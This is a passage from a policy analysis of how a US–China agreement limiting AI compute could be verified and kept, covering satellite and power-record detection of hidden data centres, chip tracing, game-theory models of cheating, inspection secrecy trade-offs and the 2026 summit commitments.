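Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by a combination of three features visible from above: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI can estimate how much power the computers use by looking at the number and size of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. Its first estimate for a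 Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

Koopmanschap and Barten show how these signs fade as a site gets smaller, assuming about one kilowatt per H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Similar buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
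| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is conspicuous. A site for 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

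The main test of this reasoning is a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). They do not report how many larger sites the sample contained or how often the program raised a false alarm. False alarms matter a great deal in a search of a whole country, because a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings.

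Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites. A program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the point at which recognition fails could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

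The figure will also vary with the hardware, because satellites detect a site's heat rather than its computing power. If a data centre uses twice as much power as its chips, 10 megawatts supports roughly 7,000 actual H100s, or about 5,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have the computing power of 12,500 H100s. Huawei's equipment at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 10 megawatts there would support fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. A site full of Huawei chips is therefore easier to find than an Nvidia site with the same computing power.

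Recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than knowing where to look for one. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or a permit. It found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after The New York Times reported that they were there. Epoch AI's public database, built this way, covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The estimate had risen to 46 per cent by 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 79.

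That is impressive for a research group working mostly from public sources, but it mainly covers American sites that nobody was trying to hide. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centres under 100 megawatts, which is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail. Some larger data centres also lack the usual visible signs. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

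Satellites with thermal cameras can also detect very large computing sites. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image from the British company SatVu that shows heat from a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where the biggest mine uses 700 megawatts. Heat alone cannot distinguish a site running AI from one mining Bitcoin.

### Electricity records

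An AI data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Investigators with access to a utility's records could look for that pattern, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run continuously. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Their average of 75 megawatts is about what a site with 75,000 H100s would need under Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption.

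The list of possible sites is still manageable for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low because it omits many Chinese sites and companies' private ones. At 0.1 megawatts the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other American businesses use a similar amount of power.

Records are most useful in combination with images, since a building that looks ordinary may have an odd electricity bill. If each search had a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular site and the two were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

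1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84 per cent

The searches would probably not be independent if a government were determined to hide the site, because it would try to defeat both searches. It might also control the records. China's main grid companies, for example, are state-owned, so American investigators would be relying on records from the government they were checking.

### Following the chips

Investigators can also trace chips from their sale. Epoch AI traced chips to their owners, but ownership was less certain for about 4.5 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce that to about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Identifying a chip's owner doesn't establish its location, but investigators can then ask the owner where it is.

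This method has had some success. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including university purchases and the corporate structure behind a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under US investigation, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. US agencies have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Trackers help only if someone already suspects the shipment, and they cannot account for chips that arrived years ago.

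Detection has also failed at least once on a very large scale. Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a processor's circuits, before the US government found out, according to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*. That was enough for about a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. The dies came from TSMC, the most closely watched chip manufacturer in the world, when US export controls already prohibited the sale.

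### Intelligence and insiders

Outsiders, not routine inspections, exposed Iran's two best-known enrichment plants. An Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments revealed Fordow in 2009. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute as they track nuclear material, using intercepted communications, human sources, infrared imaging and supply-chain records. If the United States sought an agreement before technical verification methods were ready, these agencies would have to do much of the work of certifying compliance.

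Whistleblowers could also expose a secret site. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protections among the tools of verification. Several proposals also include monitoring where leading researchers work, since a group of them disappearing from public life could indicate a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb programme because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Like every other trace, this one is weaker for smaller sites, because they employ fewer people.

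Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, but they think a search may still work if the violations that matter need more than 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide, but conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied how well a government could hide such a site.

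### Why a low limit makes hidden chips more dangerous

Suppose each country hides 100,000 H100-equivalents. For China, with a declared stock of 1.12 million, the hidden chips would add

100,000 ÷ 1,120,000 = 8.9 per cent

The hidden chips would add less than 0.7 per cent to the United States' declared stock of about 15 million. Under a limit on national stocks, the violation would therefore change China's total considerably but barely change the American total. Under a limit on training runs, however, either country's hidden site could complete the same forbidden run, regardless of how many chips the country has elsewhere.

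How large such a site has to be depends on the limit. The table assumes that each H100 runs continuously for a year at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, performing about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, and that the chips work together without losing speed.

| Limit on a training run | Smallest site that could exceed it in a year | Power at 1 kW per H100 | What 100,000 hidden H100s could reach in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
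| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 H100s | 0.08 MW | 1,300 times the limit |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 H100s | 0.8 MW | 130 times the limit |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 H100s | 79 MW | 1.3 times the limit |

To break a limit of 10²⁷, a government would need a site about eight times as large as the smallest that satellites seem able to recognise reliably. After a year of training there, its model would have used only slightly more computation than rivals could legally use. To break a limit of 10²⁴, it would need only a site that fits in a container, and a large hidden site could exceed that limit more than a thousand times over.

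However, a secret training run slightly above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would bring no advantage, because dozens of existing models already exceed it. The largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 10,000 hidden H100s about four years. For now, a site too small for satellites to find is therefore also too small to quickly train a model that overtakes the best existing ones. A strict limit is harder to enforce fully, but a violation would have to exceed it by a wide margin to be dangerous.

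Better algorithms would narrow that margin. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the 79,000 H100s required in the last row of the table would fall to fewer than 10,000 in just under two years, provided the secret project knows the new methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. A search that reduced the largest possible hidden site from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would make the run take only ten times as long.

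*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, imagines an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the agreement could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That share of the stock at the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The group says its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

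In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's contributors says such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the agreement. In the group's model, it has roughly a 10 per cent chance of secretly building AI better than top human experts by 2040. The contributor considers it much more likely that the agreement itself will collapse or badly deteriorate by then, and puts the chance at around 50 per cent.

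The scenario lets declared compute keep growing, which makes any hidden stock a smaller share of the total. If China's declared stock grew to 10 million H100-equivalents, 100,000 hidden ones would add only 1 per cent, whereas a freeze would keep the figure near 9 per cent. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the additional chips are "dry tinder", because their owners could quickly turn them to prohibited work if the agreement broke down.

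### The inventory on the first day

Inspectors can say that chips are missing only if they know how many there should be. The obvious calculation is

missing chips = chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped − chips declared

Analysts would need to know the world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to within half a per cent to notice 100,000 missing. No public estimate is nearly that accurate. The estimated range just for chips smuggled into China spans 1.3 million. If Beijing declared 100,000 too few, Washington could not tell from such figures whether China was cheating or American analysts were wrong. Washington might also accuse China of hiding chips that never existed.

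The type of limit affects how a government might want to misreport. It would gain by declaring too few chips under a fixed cap, but under a freeze at current levels it might declare too many so that it could keep building. Inspectors can catch an exaggerated declaration by counting the chips, which is easier than proving that no chips were left out.

Undeclared chips are one of Friedman's main objections to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan aims to have about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute declared within about three years, partly by using systems that nobody has built yet. Governments would still have to trust one another's initial declarations. Even if the plan succeeded, 1 per cent of compute would remain undeclared, which at the end of 2025 would have been about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

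Nuclear inspectors have also had to check for undeclared material. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, then let inspectors study years of operating records to check whether its declared uranium matched what its plants had produced. In 1992, laboratory analysis contradicted North Korea's initial declaration of how much plutonium it had separated, and the dispute grew into a crisis.

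There is no equivalent of that laboratory analysis for chips, but inspectors could use better records than those behind public estimates. Nvidia and TSMC have records of what they shipped and to whom, which inspectors could compare with customs data, serial numbers and electricity bills. Inspectors would need the same records from Huawei and SMIC, including for dies obtained through shell companies. Chinese companies with smuggled chips would be reluctant to declare them unless Washington promised not to punish them, and American officials might be equally reluctant to list the chips used by their own military and intelligence agencies.

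Since some error is unavoidable, the parties would have to agree how much to tolerate. A margin of 5 per cent would be about 56,000 H100-equivalents in China but 750,000 in the United States. A flat allowance of 100,000 each would let both countries hide a site of the same size, but China could understate its stock by a far larger proportion.

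## Whether each side would keep the agreement

Inspectors will not find every hidden chip, so any agreement leaves each government some room to cheat. Whether a government cheats depends on what it could gain, how soon the other side would respond, and how much it would lose if the agreement ended.

### When restraint pays

A simple game-theory model can combine these considerations. Suppose two governments choose in every period whether to keep the agreement or cheat. Let *R* be the value to a government of one period of mutual restraint, *T* the value of one period of undetected cheating, and *P* the value of one period of open racing, with *T* > *R* > *P*. To that government, a payoff in the next period is worth *d* times the same payoff now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. The other side detects cheating after *k* periods, and both then race permanently.

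A government that keeps its word receives *R* in every period, which is worth R ÷ (1 − d) in total. A cheat receives *T* for *k* periods and *P* ever after, which is worth

[T(1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ] ÷ (1 − d)

Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

Suppose each period of mutual restraint is worth 3 to a side, each period of an open race is worth 1, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. If cheating while the other side complies is worth 5 per period, the other side must catch it within six periods to make it unprofitable. Restraint is worth 30 in total, while six periods of cheating followed by a race are worth 28.7, and seven are worth 30.9. If cheating is worth 9 per period, the limit falls to two periods. Above 21, even one period is too long. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning. Nobody has measured what restraint is worth to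 Washington or Beijing, and a period could be a month or a year.

A government's patience matters as much as its temptation to cheat. If *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and T = 5, the limit drops from six periods to one. A government that expects to lose office soon, or fears a war over Taiwan, may care too little about later periods to be deterred by the threat of a renewed race.

The delay *k* also has to include the time the other side takes to act on what it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, offers some support for this. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it withdrew only in 2019.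 If a government needs three periods to find a violation and four to decide how to respond, the cheating side has had seven periods, one too many in the first example.

A mild response to a violation is sometimes sensible. Egel and Vaynman, in War on the Rocks, think that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. A government may tolerate a small one because the rest of the agreement is still worth having, and a country caught cheating could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to regain some trust. But leaders who expect such leniency have less to fear from being caught.

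### A temporary lead or a decisive one

The formula assumes that a side caught cheating goes back to an ordinary race. That is reasonable if the other side can resume work and catch up, but not if an AI lead can become permanent. Suppose T = 5 and three periods of secret work produce an advantage nobody can reverse. The cheating side then receives 5 in every period, even if it is caught after six, for a total worth 50, compared with 30 for restraint.

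The main dispute about the durability of a compute truce is whether each side would keep it. According to an essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the racers believe that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that the loser could face annihilation in a war. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. If one country could win a lasting monopoly on the strongest AI, neither would have that reason to accept parity.

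*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an even bleaker account, in which a country's security depends only on relative capability:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The coefficient ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. If ψ is 1 and the two countries are equal, each scores zero whether both race or both stop. In the earlier notation, *R* then equals *P*, so the right-hand side of the condition is 1 and the agreement fails however quickly violations are detected. An agreement can survive only if governments also value something that racing destroys, such as money or safety.

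The evidence so far suggests that leads are temporary, since the best Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the American ones despite a much larger gap in chips. But human researchers did most of the work behind those models. If AI systems take over the research and a small lead speeds up the next improvement, past experience will be a poor guide. A government could also break an agreement because its leaders believe that a lead will last, or that the other side believes it will, even if they are wrong.

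### The leader and the follower

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how confident of victory a government would have to be before it cheated. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *q* the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. Neither side gains by cheating if

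W × (1 − p) × q < 1

If winning is worth one and a half times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a side needs a 74 per cent chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection would make such good odds unlikely. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, though, a 56 per cent chance is enough. They acknowledge that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than many governments would judge it.

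The same inequality shows why the leader is harder to persuade to sign. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race scores 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so it narrowly prefers to race. It would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. The follower, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, scores 0.27, so it would sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. China could offer, for example, reliable supplies of rare earths.

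A country with a very secure lead might not need an agreement. The newsletter *America First* points out that the case for coordinating with China depends on the possibility that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If China can't, the United States could slow down alone.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how long a leader could stop on its own before a follower catches up. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so catching up takes about twelve months instead of six.

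A longer pause would require both countries to stop training stronger models. Gan imagines a 36-month agreement under which they do this but keep installing chips, with compute doubling every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more chips to use, so it reaches the leader's frozen position sooner. It needs twelve months if it starts when the pause does, 8.6 if it starts after a year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive to catch it in time. Eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs what each country gains from the agreement, which happens after 18.9 months with the values Gan chose.

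| Rivals in Gan's example | Time to respond at the start | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, with less compute | 12 months | month 18.9 |
| Same, with monitoring at half the cost | 12 months | month 31.8 |
| Same, with monitoring at twice the cost | 12 months | never holds |
| Follower six months behind, with equal compute | 4.4 months | never holds |
| Equal rivals, if a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | month 12.4 |
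| Equal rivals, if a 6-month lead is decisive | 6 months | never holds |

Goldstein and Salib expected nearly equal powers to agree most readily, since neither can be confident of winning. Gan's results suggest that agreements between such powers would also be the hardest to police, because each side has so little time to respond. If China closes the gap in chips, Washington may become more willing to sign an agreement but less able to rely on it. Cheaper monitoring would help a good deal. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with a follower that had equal compute could at least begin.

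The dates depend on payoffs that Gan calls illustrative, and on the assumption that overtaking the frozen leader is valuable in itself. In the same model, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first, because it does research much faster. If reaching that level first were all that mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

Gan's standard of deterrence is also lower than most governments would want. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, because a race is so much worse than cooperation. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which would do little to reassure an American president who feared a decisive Chinese breakthrough.

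In Gan's model, the time runs out because chips keep accumulating while training is paused. If the agreement also froze each country's stock of chips, a secret project in the model would gain nothing by starting later. This is a strong argument for limiting both training and chips, although better algorithms could still shorten the time.

### Fear of a common danger

If both governments fear losing control of AI, open racing is worth less to each. If this fear lowers *P* from 1 to 0 in the first example, the other side has eight periods to detect cheating instead of six. If the cheat also fears its own secret project, so that *T* falls from 5 to 4, the other side has thirteen.

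The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made a practical version of this argument before the September 2026 summit, saying that both countries needed more time to improve their control over AI. Safety research could also make an agreement more attractive to Washington. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that the American lead in tests and safeguards is assured. It thinks the next breakthrough might come from China, in which case both countries would benefit from sharing it. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9 if the follower makes a verified promise to match the leader's safety research, because the promise makes cooperation safer without changing the danger of cheating.

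Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that enough fear makes cheating irrational at any odds. If winning is worth 1.5, that happens once the risk of catastrophe exceeds a third. (They give the threshold as 1 ÷ W, but their own inequality yields 1 − 1 ÷ W, and the two agree only when W is 2.)

Gan finds that fear can also undermine an agreement. In the model's scenario, an immediate race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. A leader that believed this and caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race, since two reckless projects are more dangerous than one. The follower would know this and could cheat without fear of the response, however good the monitoring. The leader's threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough. In this version of the model, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1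 to month 10.4. Fear of AI helps governments to sign an agreement, but they must still be willing to respond to a violation, by racing or in some other way.

Whether a government would keep the agreement also depends on which danger it fears. A government that fears losing control of any very powerful system has reason to avoid building one in secret, though its leaders may persuade themselves that only the other country's engineers are careless. A government that mainly fears terrorists has less reason, because it may think it can keep a secret model out of their hands. Fear of misuse is therefore a better reason to limit releasing models than to limit training them.

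### What inspection gives away

Gan treats the cost of monitoring as financial, but governments often worry more about what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, an agreement is possible only if some level of openness lets one side detect cheating without revealing so much that this side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. An appendix shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

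Coe and Vaynman find that two states could always reach an agreement if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than in a race, and until then both would save the cost of racing. In their model, the prospect of a decisive lead prevents an agreement only because monitoring is slow or reveals too much. The argument is weaker for AI if restraint itself erodes a country's ability to respond, as it does in Gan's model.

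In Iraq, the need to verify disarmament conflicted badly with the government's need for security. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq could have accepted them in full and the 2003 war would not have happened.

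A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its land and air forces partly because foreigners would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction without inspectors. China might similarly want to hide how few of its chips are working at any moment, or how much it relies on smuggled ones.

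### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites, and each visit was also an opportunity to spy. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of a technical calculation.

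The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors, and both countries kept testing underground until around 1990. Governments could similarly limit only AI training runs so large that satellites and spies would probably detect them. That would be much easier to accept than inspections of every laboratory, but developers would then shift to whatever the agreement left out.

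### When civilian and military uses mix

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists whose work Daley uses, explain that how hard a technology is to inspect depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors must examine the technology more closely, and if it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, they will see many unrelated secrets as they do so.

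Missiles in silos are easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and look like little else. Nuclear fuel plants are harder to judge from outside, since the same equipment can serve a power station or a bomb, but states have let inspectors into them because they are few and stand apart from other industries. Biotechnology is difficult both to judge from outside and to open to inspectors. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspectors might see valuable processes in the factory that have nothing to do with weapons.

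The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for almost two decades. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but their effort failed when the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It failed partly because of the technology and partly because governments disagreed over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Those disagreements were harder to settle because inspectors would have had to enter ordinary drug companies.

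Daley places advanced computing between missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster is easy for inspectors to spot, but it may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes side by side. To check one training run, inspectors might examine the chips, their connections, how busy they are and the traffic between them. That could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the security services.

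This trade-off is the first of three warnings that Daley thinks compound one another. Another is that as AI software gets better at finding a forbidden run in a mass of records, it also gets better at extracting secrets from records that look harmless, which makes openness more dangerous. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined it with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity data. A government must also consider what a future system could infer from data that inspectors store today.

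Domestic politics can make both problems worse. If negotiators protect secrets by narrowing the inspections, some uncertainty remains, and opponents of the agreement can use it to demand further checks. Those checks would expose more secrets, which opponents in the other country can object to. But Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can also make rivals more willing to sign. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Washington and Beijing look more like the second group, so they would probably need intensive verification.

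### Whose equipment and whose secrets

A government willing to be monitored may still distrust the monitoring equipment. China suspected that Nvidia's H20 chip had hidden tracking and shut-off functions. American agencies have secretly put trackers in some server shipments, so Chinese officials have good reason to wonder whether a device that reports violations to an inspectorate might also report to Washington or let Washington control it.

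Publishing the design would not remove every doubt. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. An expert who examines a finished design may miss such a subtle flaw. Physical seals leave even more doubt, because engineers have no established way to prove that a seal will resist every attack.

Americans have more reason to fear theft. Their developers own the strongest models, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit on a single disk. According to Aarne and Petrie, one compromised device might be enough to extract a model from a protected system, whereas a forbidden training run would require many. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, and look for methods that keep models, data and code confidential. The laboratory inspectors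 that AI Frontiers proposes would have much more access, since they could also question staff about their work and examine the hardware.

The United States would have to accept the same inspections in California that it demanded of China in Inner Mongolia. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit the most sensitive American factories.

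### Narrow measurements

The INF negotiators reconciled verification with secrecy by limiting what inspections measured. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed regular access to only one missile factory. A sensor there could determine whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but considered the remaining risk acceptable. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that the inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it.

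An agreement on compute could use the same approach. A limit on the connection between groups of chips, or a meter that reports only their total power use, reveals much less than access to the code. Daley proposes "filterability" as a general standard, meaning that the evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not meet this standard. In Daley's view, it is still conjecture whether anyone could build such a system to withstand a determined government.

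Restricting what inspectors may see also makes violations easier to miss or slower to confirm, which raises *k* in the formula at the start. A narrow measurement is therefore most useful when the temptation to cheat is moderate. If the parties have six periods to detect a violation, they can give up some speed to protect their secrets, but if they have only two, they probably can't.

### Jointly built equipment

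Aarne and Petrie describe several ways for rivals to build monitoring devices that both sides could trust. The rivals could review an existing design together or develop a new one, with engineers from each side justifying every choice to the other. An engineer would find it harder to introduce a hidden weakness if they had to explain why the device needed it.

If the United States and China could not cooperate closely enough to share a security processor, each could supply its own. Both processors would do the same calculation, and the device would lock if the answers differed. A backdoor in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese one had the same flaw. The processors would still need a casing that both sides trusted, perhaps one enclosure inside another, each made by a different country. Duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5 to 10 per cent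 of the chip's cost, which seems modest compared with the harm of having no agreement.

Factories could still alter a good design, so Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors from both sides watch production and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, the chance of finding at least one in a batch of 1,000 altered devices would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

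That might deter a large operation, but a batch of ten altered devices would escape detection 99 per cent of the time. Random sampling therefore does much more to prevent a large forbidden training run than to prevent the theft of a model, which may take only one device.

An agreement's stability also depends on whether the equipment only reports what a chip has done or blocks forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most cases. If one country found a way to disable the blocks on its own chips, its rival might need a long time to do the same. Under a reporting system, the rival could respond as soon as it learned of the violation. However, both countries would keep a great many unrestricted chips, so a collapse could start a very fast race.

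### Neutral inspectors

A third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether each country had complied. Coe and Vaynman write that states distrust such inspectors because they may favour the other side and keep quiet about its violations, or because the other side's spies may join the team, as the CIA's did in Iraq. Neutral experts may also be scarce in AI, since many of the people who understand the largest training runs work for the American and Chinese companies that the inspectors would have to check.

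A team with members from both sides could make use of their suspicion of each other. Aarne and Petrie suggest having one representative of each major bloc present at the factories that make the devices. The representatives would not have to be impartial, as long as neither could act alone.

Verification measures need years of testing, and rivals can do some of it before they agree on any limit. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare such measures. The INF negotiators took seven years, including a long break, to agree on inspections, even though both sides already knew how to recognise the missiles.

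## What each side would have to promise, and how promises would be enforced

### What the two governments have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had made several promises to each other about AI. None limited chips, and most were too vague for an inspector to check.

The clearest promises come from the Washington summit in September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's version of the agreement, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same as the American one quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

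The leaders disagreed more about the purpose of the talks. According to War on the Rocks, China's account of their meeting added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American AI up to China while he was ahead.

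The November summit in Shenzhen produced broader language, but the two sides agreed less about what it meant. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement on military AI in an interview covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target during an attack ordered by a general would violate the first version but not the second.

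Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. A day earlier, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how that agreement will work.

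All of these are confidence-building measures at most. Either country could double its stock of AI chips, or train a model ten times larger than any before, without breaking any promise. Such measures can still be useful and can lead to more. The United States used the 1963 hotline to talk to the Soviet Union during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which later carried the routine notifications that their arms-control treaties required. A working channel for AI incidents could likewise one day carry notices of large training runs.

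A limit on compute would have to be precise, because inspectors need a number to check. So far, the United States and China have found vague wording convenient. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes the result of the May summit as a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals, Beijing advertised a doctrine and both claimed stability. In November the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for this relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

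### The Brookings–Fudan proposals

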